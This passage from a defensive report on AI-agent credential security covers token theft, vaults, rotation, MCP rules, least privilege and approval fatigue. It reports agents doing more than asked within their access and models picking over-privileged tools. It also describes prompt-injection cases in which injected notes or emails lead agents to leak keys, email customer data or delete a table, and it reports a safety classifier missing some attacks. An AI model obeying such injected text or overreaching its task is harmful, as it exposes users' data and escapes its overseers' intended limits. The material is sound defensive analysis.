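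Using a victim's own AI also isn't entirely new. The s1ngularity malware of 2025 prompted AI agents on infected computers to look for files that might contain secrets. Segal's narrower claim, that Binance is the first large incident to raise the question publicly, seems reasonable. His company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, and he has no obvious commercial reason to emphasize the AI tool.

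### Who loses what, and who notices

| | Running the victim's model | Acting through the victim's tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attacker gains | Computing time, and sometimes stored conversations | Data, more credentials or money |
| What limits the loss | The account's usage limit and how long the credential works | The value of everything the tools can reach |
| Largest loss described above | About $1 million for one victim | About $6.3 billion at Binance |
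| Likely first sign | Unusual usage or charges | A warning from another company, or the damage itself |
| Effect of revoking the credential | The charges stop | Further access stops, but the attacker keeps what they took |

A company whose model access has been stolen has a good chance of noticing first, since the charges appear on its own bill. How soon it notices depends on how often it checks. At $100,000 a day, a company that reads only its monthly invoice could owe $3 million by the end of the month, unless the account has a limit. A careful reseller could also spread the requests over so many keys that no single bill changed much. A company that runs a model on its own hardware gets no per-request bill and might notice only that the model had become slow.

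Data theft through a tool produces no such invoice. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft notified the organisations affected by the Drift thefts, so many customers probably learned about the attack from those notices. Twelve days passed between the earliest known access and the revocation of the tokens, ample time to export the records of a company Larkfield's size.

Binance did receive an internal warning, but it was about large transfers. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which gives the loss in Singapore dollars, reports that the attackers emptied five wallets of one cryptocurrency in four minutes and were still taking other cryptocurrencies nearly four hours after they began. Binance froze about $2.85 billion. It is repaying its customers, but Larkfield couldn't do the equivalent for clinics whose records had leaked.

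LLMjacking can also cause worse problems than the bill. If buyers use Larkfield's key to write malware, the requests appear to the model provider to come from Larkfield. The provider might then suspend the account, and Larkfield's assistant would stop working while Larkfield explained what had happened.

### Why the service accepts the request

A stolen copy of a bearer token passes the same checks as the original. Salesforce accepted Drift's tokens because Drift had permission to read the records the attackers exported. The thefts did not depend on a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, so Salesforce could not have prevented them with a patch.

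A service can more easily detect misuse of a person's credentials than of an integration's. A salesperson who signs in from a new country at four in the morning may have to confirm the login on a phone. An integration runs at all hours from a data centre, with no one available to confirm its logins. Reading ten thousand records in a row would be strange for a salesperson, but an integration may do it every night.

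Attackers can also make their tests look like ordinary mistakes. The faulty requests Brucato describes resemble the errors developers make when they connect a new program to a model. The requests attackers send after a successful test are even harder to detect, because a model provider that receives a well-formed request with Larkfield's key has little reason to doubt that Larkfield sent it.

Clues outside the token may still reveal an attacker. The Drift attackers often connected through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and their software identified itself by names that Google later published so that victims could search for them. Standard token checks don't cover the network or the software name. At Binance, even checking the computer's identity might have helped little, because the attackers used an engineer's token from the engineers' own machines. Large transfers revealed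 the attack after the theft had begun.

### Why a new password may not help

After a break-in, most people change their password first. This stops a thief who has the password, but it may not stop one who has an application's token, because the application doesn't use the password.

Suppose a thief copies the refresh token that renews the Larkfield assistant's access to a salesperson's mail. The salesperson notices something odd and chooses a new password:

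1. The mail provider now rejects the old password.
2. The provider also has a record that the salesperson once allowed the assistant to read and send mail. The new password doesn't necessarily cancel that permission.
3. The thief presents the refresh token, along with the application's own secret if the provider requires one. The provider finds that the permission is still in force and issues a new access token.
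4. The thief carries on reading the mail, and can repeat the previous step whenever the access token expires.

The tokens that connect applications to an account often keep working after a password change, which saves users from reconnecting each application. Some providers cancel certain tokens when the password changes, so whether a token still works depends on the service and the type of token. API keys and personal access tokens often keep working too.

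Larsen and colleagues list revoking tokens and resetting passwords as separate steps for Drift's customers. A company that reset only its employees' passwords could have left the attackers with access to Salesforce until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens.

The salesperson can roughly check whether the token survived by using the assistant the next day, when any short-lived access token should have expired. If the assistant can still read the mailbox without a new login, its refresh token and the thief's copy probably both still work.

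## Keeping secrets away from the model, rotating them and revoking them

Larkfield would have less to revoke after a break-in if its assistant had never held a refresh token. Larkfield could instead keep its credentials in a vault, an encrypted store for secrets, and let a broker use them. A broker is a program that makes requests on an agent's behalf and adds the credential itself. Many products combine a vault and a broker.

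Vaults, which predate agents, either release a key to any application with permission to ask for it or use the key for the application without releasing it. *CapSeal* (2026), which proposes a broker for agents, points out that existing products of both kinds trust the application making the request. That is a poor assumption for an agent, because a malicious sentence in a customer's record may be able to steer it. Many developers do not use a vault at all. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), agent software still handles secrets in an improvised way, with no standard practice for protecting them.

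### How a broker makes the call

Suppose Larkfield moves the repository token out of the assistant's settings and into a vault with a broker:

1. An administrator stores the token and records the only address it is for, which is GitHub's.
2. The assistant receives the name of the connection, "repository", and nothing else.
3. A salesperson asks whether a bug fix has shipped. The model writes a call that names the connection and the information it wants.
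4. The assistant's application sends this request to the broker without a token.
5. The broker checks that the request is going to GitHub, adds the token and sends it on.
6. GitHub answers, and the broker returns the answer without the token.

Larkfield's database tool already hides its key from the model, but a broker also hides the token from the application and from any code that the agent writes or installs. A debugging line left in a skill by mistake therefore can't print the token. An attacker who took over the application's server could send requests through the broker while they had access to the server, but couldn't steal the token. The broker in *CapSeal* is stricter because it ties each permission to one session and accepts only predefined kinds of request.

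Someone still has to put the secret in the vault, and the easiest way is to paste it into the chat. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids MCP servers from asking for passwords, keys or tokens in an ordinary form inside the application. The server must send the user to a web page instead, so that the secret reaches neither the application nor the model. A malicious server could use the same feature for phishing, so the application must show the page's address and ask for consent before opening it.

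Standards writers have begun to treat this separation as a basic requirement. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, write that the model must not have access to the credentials of the agent or its tools. The draft comes from employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta. It is only a proposal, but an IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version.

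### Five stages of exposure

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the exposure of a key into five stages. ("Tokens" in the title means the pieces of text that a model reads.)

| Stage | What happens | How it could happen at Larkfield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | A reusable secret enters a prompt, a source file or a tool's settings | An engineer pastes the database key into the chat to test a query |
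| Propagation | Software copies it into histories, logs, memory, generated code or error messages | The chat history and a debugging log both keep the key |
| Trigger | A prompt injection or an ordinary mistake leads the model to disclose or misuse it | A customer's note tells the assistant to repeat any keys it has seen |
| Execution | The key permits reading, changing or deleting data | An attacker reads every customer record |
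| Persistence | The key keeps working away from the original agent and user | The attacker returns a month later from another computer |

Custody can prevent the first two stages by design, since software can't copy a key it never received. Kenney and colleagues say that custody alone does not address execution and persistence. This seems right about execution but seems to slightly understate custody's effect on persistence, because an attacker who never obtains the key can't use it to return. Custody also can't stop the engineer from pasting a key into the chat out of habit, so Kenney and colleagues recommend software that detects and blocks pasted keys.

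### A test of one vault

Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which sells a vault of this kind, and on 27 September 2026 they tested it in two experiments. In each one they attached a single connection and ran code in the isolated environment where Corvic's agents run theirs. The code then looked for the key. The researchers had written down the expected result of every check beforehand, and all 16 security checks came out as expected:

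- **Using the key.** With the GitHub connection attached, the code got an authenticated answer from GitHub without supplying a token.
- **Finding the key.** The code found no key in the environment's 20 variables, in 12 common storage places or in the request it had prepared for GitHub.
- **Sending the key elsewhere.** Three public services that repeat whatever they receive showed no key. A request to OpenAI's interface failed for lack of a credential.
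- **Borrowing another identity.** The code could not reach the addresses from which programs in Amazon's and Google's clouds collect credentials.

The successful GitHub request shows that the environment had a working key and a network connection, so the lack of either can't explain why the code found no key.

The other experiment did not succeed. It used FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which expects the key in the web address of each request. The connection was configured to send the key in a header instead, so FRED rejected the request because the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues report this as a configuration failure with a secure outcome. The result weakens the experiment somewhat, since FRED's reply does not show whether the broker attached a key at all.

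The study is better evidence that the design can work than that it is hard to defeat, because the vendor ran only a few checks and nobody attacked the system. The checks did not cover requests redirected to another address or a compromised destination. A compromised service could include the key in its reply, and the broker might pass it on to the agent.

Kenney and colleagues also concede that an agent without a secret can still carry out a destructive action if it has permission. They scored eight threats before and after adding the vault by multiplying likelihood and impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connection with too many permissions from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the order is plausible. If Larkfield's repository token can delete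 code, the broker will attach it to a request to delete code, and only narrower permissions or a separate check on the action would help.

### The arithmetic of rotation

Rotation limits how long a stolen key works. Suppose Larkfield replaces its database key every 90 days, each old key stops working as soon as it is replaced, and a thief is equally likely to copy the key at any moment. The stolen key then works for between 0 and 90 more days, or 45 on average.

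If a key's full lifetime is *L*, the chance that it expires within a time *t* of its theft is *t/L*, or 100% if *t* is longer than *L*. Larkfield's key lasts 90 days, or 2,160 hours, so the chance that it expires within six hours of its theft is 6/2,160, or about 0.3%.

| Full lifetime | Average time left after theft | Chance of expiring within six hours | Chance of expiring within five minutes |
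| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 days | 45 days | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 25% | 0.3% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 100% | 8% |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 100% | 33% |

Routine rotation is therefore almost useless against an attack as fast as the six-hour campaign. Larkfield would have to replace the key every 12 hours to have even a 50% chance of it expiring in time. A one-hour token would always expire within six hours, but in the five-minute ARTEX case it would have had only an 8% chance of expiring in time.

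Rotation works much better against old copies of keys. Replacing keys every 90 days would have disabled at least half of the working credentials that Truffle Security found in public code, long before anyone counted them. If a broker of stolen logins keeps a key in stock for a month, a 90-day key has a one in three chance of expiring in that time, and a 30-day key is certain to expire.

The assumption about timing can be wrong in a way that helps the thief. Malware that stays on the server can copy each new key on the day Larkfield issues it, giving the thief nearly the full 90 days to use it.

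### Short-lived tokens

Short-lived tokens depend on software that renews them, because replacing a key by hand every hour is impractical. Arcade, a company that builds tools for agents, says access tokens in MCP usually last 15 minutes to an hour. The application can use a refresh token to renew the access token without involving the user.

The one-hour limit does not stop a thief who also has the refresh token. A malicious application can also get a refresh token without stealing one, by registering as an application that uses them and waiting for a user to approve it. Model Context Protocol therefore allows authorization servers to apply extra checks before issuing refresh tokens.

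Replacing the refresh token at every use can also expose a theft. MCP requires this replacement for applications that can't keep a secret of their own. Suppose a thief copies a refresh token and uses it before the application does. The server gives the thief a new token and cancels the old one. When the application later presents the old token, the reuse shows that two parties have had it. The server can't distinguish the thief from the application, so it cancels the new token too, and the user has to log in again.

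This only works if the real application tries to renew again. If the salesperson is on holiday for two weeks, the thief may be the only one renewing, and the server receives an ordinary sequence of requests.

### Tokens bound to one client

A bearer token works for anyone who has it. A bound token works only together with a private key, which stays with the application that obtained the token. The most relevant standard is called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), and it works roughly like this:

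1. The application creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. It proves to the authorization server that it has the private key. The server records the matching public key in the access token.
3. For each request, the application signs a short statement naming the address and the time.
4. The service checks the signature against the public key in the token and rejects the request if they don't match.

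Practical DevSecOps' *What Are Sender-Constrained Tokens (DPoP) in MCP?* explains that a stolen token is useless without the matching private key, which the thief would need to produce the signature. Binding a token to a key therefore protects better against theft from logs, caches and suppliers' databases than a short lifetime, which still gives the thief a few minutes to use the token. Binding could have blocked thefts like those from Drift if the attackers had copied the tokens but not the keys, although Drift's customers would have depended on Salesforce to support the standard.

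As with device-bound sessions, malware on the application's machine could still use the token there. The malware may also copy the private key unless special hardware protects it.

### What revocation cancels

Revocation cancels a credential before it expires, and how quickly it works depends on how the service checks credentials. A service normally looks up an API key in its own records, so deleting the key there stops it from working almost immediately. Many OAuth access tokens contain a signed list of what they permit, which a service can check without contacting the authorization server. The service may therefore keep accepting such a token after the authorization server has cancelled the user's permission.

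Kasselman and colleagues describe two ways to close this gap. The service can check each token it receives with the authorization server, or it can subscribe to warnings about cancelled sessions and suspected theft, and discard stored tokens when a warning arrives. They also treat short token lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. If a service never checks whether a token has been cancelled, a one-hour token will work for at most an hour after cancellation, whereas a signed token with no expiry date could work indefinitely.

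### What MCP requires

MCP's current authorization rules date from 28 July 2026. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, schedule the next version for 30 March 2027. The main rules about credentials are these:

| Rule | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Use authorization at all | Optional |
| Follow these rules on a web-based server that does use authorization | Recommended |
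| Accept only tokens issued for this server, and never pass them to another service | Required |
| Store tokens securely and keep access tokens out of web addresses | Required |
| Protect the one-time login code with a secret that only the application knows | Required |
| Check which authorization server sent the login response, if the response names one | Required |
| Replace refresh tokens at each use, for applications that can't keep a secret | Required |
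| Issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended, with no stated maximum |

A method called PKCE protects the login code with a secret. The application generates the secret at the start of a login and must present it to exchange the code for a token, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. An application must refuse to continue if the authorization server does not support PKCE.

The July version adds a check on which authorization server sent a response, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The check protects an application that uses several authorization servers when an attacker controls one of them. Without it, the attacker might get the application to send them a login code issued by an honest server. Authorization servers don't yet have to identify themselves in the response, though a later version is expected to require this. The July version also forbids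 an application from reusing its own credentials with a different authorization server.

Authorization remains optional in the new version of the protocol, although SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the version mandates the OAuth 2.1 standard. The article also relays a warning from the internet company Akamai about secrets in web request headers. The new version lets developers copy a tool's inputs into headers, which proxies and logging software often record, so a developer who copied an API key this way could expose it to everyone who reads those logs.

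A better specification also doesn't change a server that is already running. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up, so Larkfield needs to ask which version of the specification each of its servers follows.

Bound tokens are not yet part of the core rules. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list finalising DPoP as future work. They also explain that authorization today assumes that a person approves access in a browser, while more and more agents run in the cloud with no user present. Developers of these agents often use pasted API keys and long-lived tokens instead. The maintainers want to replace these with a standard way for servers to recognise an agent.

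### When rotation causes an outage

Many engineers put off replacing keys because a mistake can take down the service. On 21 March 2025, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare were replacing the credentials that its file storage service, R2, uses to reach stored data. According to Cloudflare's timeline, they left an option out of a command, which sent the new credentials to the wrong copy of the program. They believed the live service had the new credentials and removed the old ones at 20:37 UTC. Customers were affected from 21:38. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, every attempt to save data failed, along with about 35% of attempts to read it, according to Cyber Security News' *Password Rotation Error*.

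The usual remedy is to keep the old and new keys working together for a while, and to remove the old one only after checking usage records to confirm that nothing still uses it. Watching for errors after the removal would not have been enough for Cloudflare, because they took an hour to appear. Daily Security Review's *Cloudflare R2 Service Outage* reports that Cloudflare afterwards made automated deployment mandatory and required a second check on high-impact changes such as this one. Frequent rotation probably helps too, since a company that replaces its keys every day has to automate the work and will find broken steps sooner.

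### When the thief steals the new key

An overlap between old and new credentials is sensible for routine rotation but dangerous after a theft, as the maintainers of the vulnerability scanner Trivy found in March 2026. An attacker had broken in at the end of February, and the maintainers disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced their credentials. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, later found that the replacement was incomplete and that the attacker had kept some access through credentials that still worked.

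The security company Mondoo adds that the maintainers revoked the credentials over a few days rather than all at once. Mondoo says the attacker could have used a token that was still valid during that time to steal the new secrets, but the attacker may have needed only the old credentials that the maintainers missed.

On 19 March the attacker used this access to publish a malicious version of Trivy and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a related GitHub tool to malicious code. The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, but the attacker probably used the compromised scanner to obtain LiteLLM's publishing credentials in that time.

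The case is a good argument for rotating every key rather than for abandoning rotation. Replacing nine keys out of ten may achieve very little if an attacker can use the tenth to read the replacements. A vault can make this worse if the remaining old key opens it, but it can help if an administrator can use it to cancel every key from one place.

### Services that only offer static keys

Many services issue only API keys, so Larkfield can't use one-hour tokens with them. Kasselman and colleagues call static keys an antipattern for agents because they are long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to the program that uses them, but Larkfield can't redesign a supplier's login system.

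Larkfield can put the static key in a broker and give the agent a short-lived credential for the broker. A thief who copies that credential has minutes or hours to use it, even though the static key lasts for years. Larkfield still has to replace the static key from time to time, and the broker has to support the way the service receives the key, which went wrong with FRED.

This arrangement also makes the broker a more valuable target. Hugging Face disclosed in June 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace them. For a small company, moving five keys from scattered settings files into one well-run vault is probably still worthwhile, because the company will at least know which keys to cancel.

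### After a suspected theft

Revoking a key and issuing its replacement are separate steps, and the difference matters most when the thief may still be inside. Cancelling the old key gives the thief nothing, so Larkfield should not delay it. Sending a new key to an infected machine may hand it straight over. If malware has run on the server that holds Larkfield's database key and repository token, the engineers could proceed in this order:

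1. **List what the malware could reach.** This includes refresh tokens, login sessions, keys to the vault and anything in old logs. The list is much quicker to make if Larkfield already has an inventory of each credential's owner, permissions and expiry date, which Kenney and colleagues recommend.
2. **Disconnect the server and save its logs.** Disconnecting it stops further copying. Wiping it at this point could destroy the evidence of what the thief took.
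3. **Revoke everything on the list together.** The assistant will stop working, which is better than leaving a valid key with which the thief can collect the replacements. If the thief is already using a key, this step should come first, even if the list is incomplete.
4. **Look for credentials the thief created.** New tokens and newly approved applications can survive the revocation.
5. **Rebuild the server from a clean copy.** Larkfield should also remove the package or skill that brought in the malware, or the new server may be infected in the same way.
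6. **Issue new credentials and test both sets.** The engineers should confirm that the live service uses the new key and that the old one fails. The new credentials should also permit less than the old ones, if possible.
7. **Find out what the thief did.** The search has to begin at the earliest possible date of the theft, which may be weeks before anyone noticed. If the thief copied emails or support cases, Larkfield has to look for passwords and keys in those as well and start again with any it finds.

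A company that can't tolerate an outage may want to keep the old key active until the replacement works. This is reasonable when an engineer has published a key by mistake and nothing suggests that anyone has used it. The overlap should last minutes rather than days. If there is malware on the server, an outage usually does less harm than leaving the old key active. Larkfield's salespeople can look up contract dates by hand for an afternoon, but the company can't get customer records back once a thief has copied them.

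## Least privilege and approval of tool calls

How much a thief can copy before Larkfield revokes a key depends on what the key permits. Least privilege means giving each user, agent and tool only the permissions its task needs. It limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, however quickly the thief acts, but it doesn't prevent theft.

### Whose permissions count

Three sets of permissions combine in a tool call:

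- **U**, what the user may do.
- **A**, what the agent's settings allow, such as which tools it may call.
- **C**, what the tool's credential allows at the outside service.

Some agents inherit their user's rights, so a request succeeds only if the user's rights (U), the agent's settings (A) and the credential (C) all allow it (U ∩ A ∩ C). An agent with its own rights has the same access whoever uses it, so only the agent's settings and the credential limit a request (A ∩ C). A thief who copies the credential and uses it from another computer also bypasses the agent and gets everything in C. Stricter agent settings don't reduce the thief's access, so the limit has to be in the credential itself or at the service that accepts it.

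Larkfield's assistant mixes these arrangements. It inherits the salesperson's rights for mail, because the mail token opens only that salesperson's mailbox. It has its own rights in the database through the service account. The repository token is the worst of the three because it gives an engineer's rights to an assistant that salespeople use.

Permissions also add up across tools. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools. Developers tend to request more scopes as they add features, but rarely drop scopes when they remove features.

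### What ATLAS recommends

MITRE has a separate mitigation for each of three situations:

- **Privileged agents** have more rights than a normal user, or serve several users. Their owners should assign permissions by role, or by attributes such as the kind of record, and grant only what the agent's tasks require.
- **Single-user agents** act for one person. They should use access delegated from that person's account, and should never have a permission that the person lacks. The owner should also shut down the agent's access when nobody needs it any more.
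- **Shared tools** serve several agents. A shared tool should take on the identity and restrictions of whichever agent is calling it, so that a weak agent can't borrow a strong one's access.

Giving the agent the user's own rights is usually safer when people might misuse it, since nobody can use it to do something they couldn't do themselves. But this would break Larkfield's repository tool, because no salesperson has a login to the repository. An agent with its own account can have far fewer rights than any employee, and Larkfield can close that account without locking anyone out. For the repository, a separate account with very few permissions is the better choice.

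Many shared tools don't check who is calling them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers (40.55%) exposed their tools without authentication. Some may offer only public information, but one let anybody who connected query more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names and phone numbers.

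*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 public MCP servers for databases and compared the access specified in each one's setup instructions with what its code did. For 207 of them (81.5%), the instructions specified a higher class of access than the code needed. The instructions for 47 servers called for full administrative rights, although 31 of those servers only read or added data. The study did not examine live systems, so some companies may have granted less access than the instructions specified.

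When several servers share one database account, the database can't distinguish between them. Ma and colleagues showed the danger with a server that was meant only for reports but whose account had administrative rights. Hostile text led the server to delete a table of user data, and the database logged a valid command from an authorised account. Their remedy sets a permission limit for each server, such as "read only", and has the host computer block any command that exceeds it. In tests on 123 working servers, this reduced the median number of queries handled per second by 13.6%. The limit can't control which tables a server reads, and it doesn't apply to a thief who uses the account's credentials from a computer that doesn't enforce it. A separate read-only database account would restrict both the server and anyone who stole its credentials.

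### Reducing Larkfield's three credentials

The assistant needs to read mail, look up contracts and check whether bug fixes have shipped. Suppose its database key permits more than reading, like the keys specified in most of the setup instructions above.

| Credential | What a thief can do now | Reduced permissions | What a thief could still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mail token | Read one salesperson's mail and send mail in their name | Read mail | Read all of that mail |
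| Database key | Read, change and delete every customer record | Read each clinic's name, contract date and account notes | Copy those three fields for every clinic |
| Repository token | Read and change every repository the engineer can open, indefinitely | Read one repository for 30 days | Read that repository's code until the token expires |

Without permission to send mail, the assistant can only draft replies, which is somewhat less convenient for the salespeople because they have to send them. The restriction prevents someone who steals the assistant's credentials from writing to clinics as a trusted salesperson. Read access is still dangerous because the mailbox may receive password-reset links.

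Reducing database access helps most because a thief could no longer destroy records or copy the other fields. The account notes may still contain private details, and the key still covers every clinic because all the salespeople share it. Larkfield could go further by giving the tool a short-lived token for each salesperson, limited to that person's clinics.

The best way to limit the assistant's access to the repository may be to remove its repository token, so that a thief can't steal it. Larkfield's build system could publish a list of shipped fixes on an internal page, and the assistant could read that page instead.

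### Approval, limits and isolation

Permissions decide what an agent can ever do. Three other MITRE mitigations control what it does during a particular task.

Human approval requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. MITRE advises matching the level of oversight to the action's consequences. Small, repetitive actions may need very little oversight, while the most serious may need several approvers from different organisations.

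A second mitigation restricts tools once untrusted text has entered the model's input. The agent might be barred from calling certain tools automatically, or have to ask first. This could have helped in a demonstration recorded by MITRE. Researchers at Zenity built a customer service agent that read an inbox, looked up customers' histories and emailed the right consultant. They then sent it messages containing prompt injections, and the agent emailed out private customer data. Microsoft, whose software they had used, later blocked those prompts, but MITRE warns that others may still work.

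At Larkfield, the account notes are untrusted because customers can write in them. If every lookup returns the notes, the restriction will almost always apply. The database tool should therefore return only the contract date unless the salesperson asks for more. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats this as another level of least privilege, which limits the data a tool returns as well as the actions it can take.

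Isolation, which MITRE calls segmentation, puts boundaries between components. Larkfield could run each tool in its own container, let it connect only to the service it needs, and limit how often the agent can call it. A poisoned package in the database tool could then copy the database key but not the mail token, and sending the key out would be hard. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, isolation takes work to maintain because each new capability needs its own configuration.

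| Case | Approval | Limits after untrusted text | Isolation | Narrow permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A customer's note tells the assistant to email records out | Works if the person reads the request | Works if the limits cover sending mail | Helps if the tool can only write to known addresses | Works if the assistant can't send mail |
| The assistant finds a key in old mail and sends it to an attacker | Works if the person notices the key | Works if the limits cover sending mail | Helps in the same way | Works if the assistant can't send mail |
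| A thief controls a salesperson's session | Fails, because the thief can approve | Does little, because the thief gives the orders | Slows bulk copying | Reduces the damage |
| A poisoned package copies a token from the server | Fails | Fails | May stop it | Reduces the damage |
| A thief uses a copied token from another computer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Reduces the damage |

In the last case, the thief makes no tool call, so Larkfield has nothing to approve or restrict. This is consistent with MITRE's guidance, which lists approval and the limits on untrusted text against only three techniques, all involving an agent calling its tools. For replayed tokens, MITRE recommends enforcing authorisation and watching for unusual use.

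MITRE doesn't link its three permission mitigations to replayed tokens either, and that mapping seems too narrow. The mitigations cover how agents and tools are configured, but Larkfield would normally implement them partly by limiting what the tokens permit, so a thief could also do less with a stolen one.

Isolating the tools also doesn't protect a token held by the application itself. MITRE records that researchers at the security company Lumia took login tokens from the memory of the desktop applications for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker with such a token could read the victim's conversations and add instructions to them. Anthropic closed Lumia's report because the attacker would already need to have access to the victim's computer.

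### What the defensive products cover

Companies can buy products that apply some of these controls. In April 2026, Rostamzadeh and colleagues published a comparison of 13 products that shows where protection is weakest. Its figures reflect what the products are positioned to do, not how they performed in tests.

| Layer | Attacks | Highest coverage by one product | Average of the 13 products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
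| Model provider | 9 | 44% | 16% |
| Application | 13 | 38% | 14% |
| Client software | 11 | 36% | 12% |
| Server | 6 | 50% | 24% |
| Network | 4 | 50% | 8% |
| Registry | 6 | 100% | 26% |

The averages are calculated from the researchers' figures. The 100% figure is doubtful, because their attack-by-attack table doesn't seem to show any product covering all six registry attacks. The general pattern is more reliable than any one product's score.

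The application layer matters most for least privilege because it determines which tools an agent may call, but products cover it poorly. Only two address agents being led to use resources beyond the limits the user intended. At most three cover credential theft, and at most three cover token theft. Only one covers the interception of traffic between client and server, which could expose a token in transit.

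Several attacks have no coverage, including control-flow hijacking and the poisoning of messages between agents. In control-flow hijacking, an attacker diverts an agent from its intended sequence of steps, perhaps to make it skip a check. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend stronger policy checks, narrower permissions and better audit records in the application. Larkfield could start on all three without buying a product.

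### Coarse scopes

Larkfield can only grant the permissions that a service offers. Gmail, for example, has no scope that lets an ordinary application save drafts without also letting it send them. GitHub's permission to read a repository's releases also covers its code.

Some tasks have no single smallest sufficient set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish to find, for each task, the sufficient sets that couldn't be made any smaller. In 29.8 to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, there were at least two such sets, neither of which contained the other. The rate for Google was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so real agents may meet the problem more or less often.

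Xu gives the example of reading a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two scopes is enough. One covers 286 operations in 10 services but allows changes to data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. A company worried about sabotage should prefer the read-only scope, and one worried about leaks may prefer the narrower one.

A vendor's risk ratings may not be enough to decide which permission to grant. Two Microsoft permissions for managing applications' access have the same rating, although one allows access to 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the other to 11.

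Xu also had six leading models choose between grants. They picked one of the minimal grants in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% another option was no worse on any of Xu's four risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This seems right because the choice depends on what the company most wants to protect. If every available scope is too broad, a broker that accepts only certain requests can narrow access further.

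### Tasks nobody foresaw

People value agents partly because they can handle requests that nobody planned for, so their owners can't list in advance every permission an agent will need. Developers are tempted to grant every permission at the start, because an agent with too few keeps failing.

An agent can instead start with very few permissions and request more as needed, as MCP recommends. Xu's results suggest that this approach grants few unnecessary permissions. On 23,448 generated Google workflows, acquiring permissions one step at a time led to the same minimum as planning the whole workflow in 98.8 to 99.5% of cases. But it causes more interruptions, and each new permission needs an expiry date or the grants will accumulate.

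Software can also work out the permissions from the user's request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for more than the user intended. The model's own judgement isn't a reliable substitute. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that models tested on the ToolPrivBench benchmark often chose a more powerful tool than they needed, especially after a temporary failure.

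An agent can exceed its task without exceeding its permissions, even when those permissions are well chosen. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their granted access. Larkfield's assistant, for example, could use its permitted access to read a salesperson's whole mailbox to answer a question about one clinic.

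### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to permission requests after seeing too many of them. The largest measurements come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of the requested actions are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

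Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code.

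The wording of the prompts is also a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

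People do better with fewer, clearer approval prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and because questionable actions were common.

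Yan also tested rules that people set in advance, which could in principle avoid the fatigue. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action. Only "never" blocks an action without another prompt, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

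Another option is to let software review the actions and ask a person only about the doubtful ones. Anthropic's auto mode, which does this with a classifier, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded without safeguards, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the classifier's effect. In a separate test with attacks designed to fool it, the classifier still missed 7% after improvements. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

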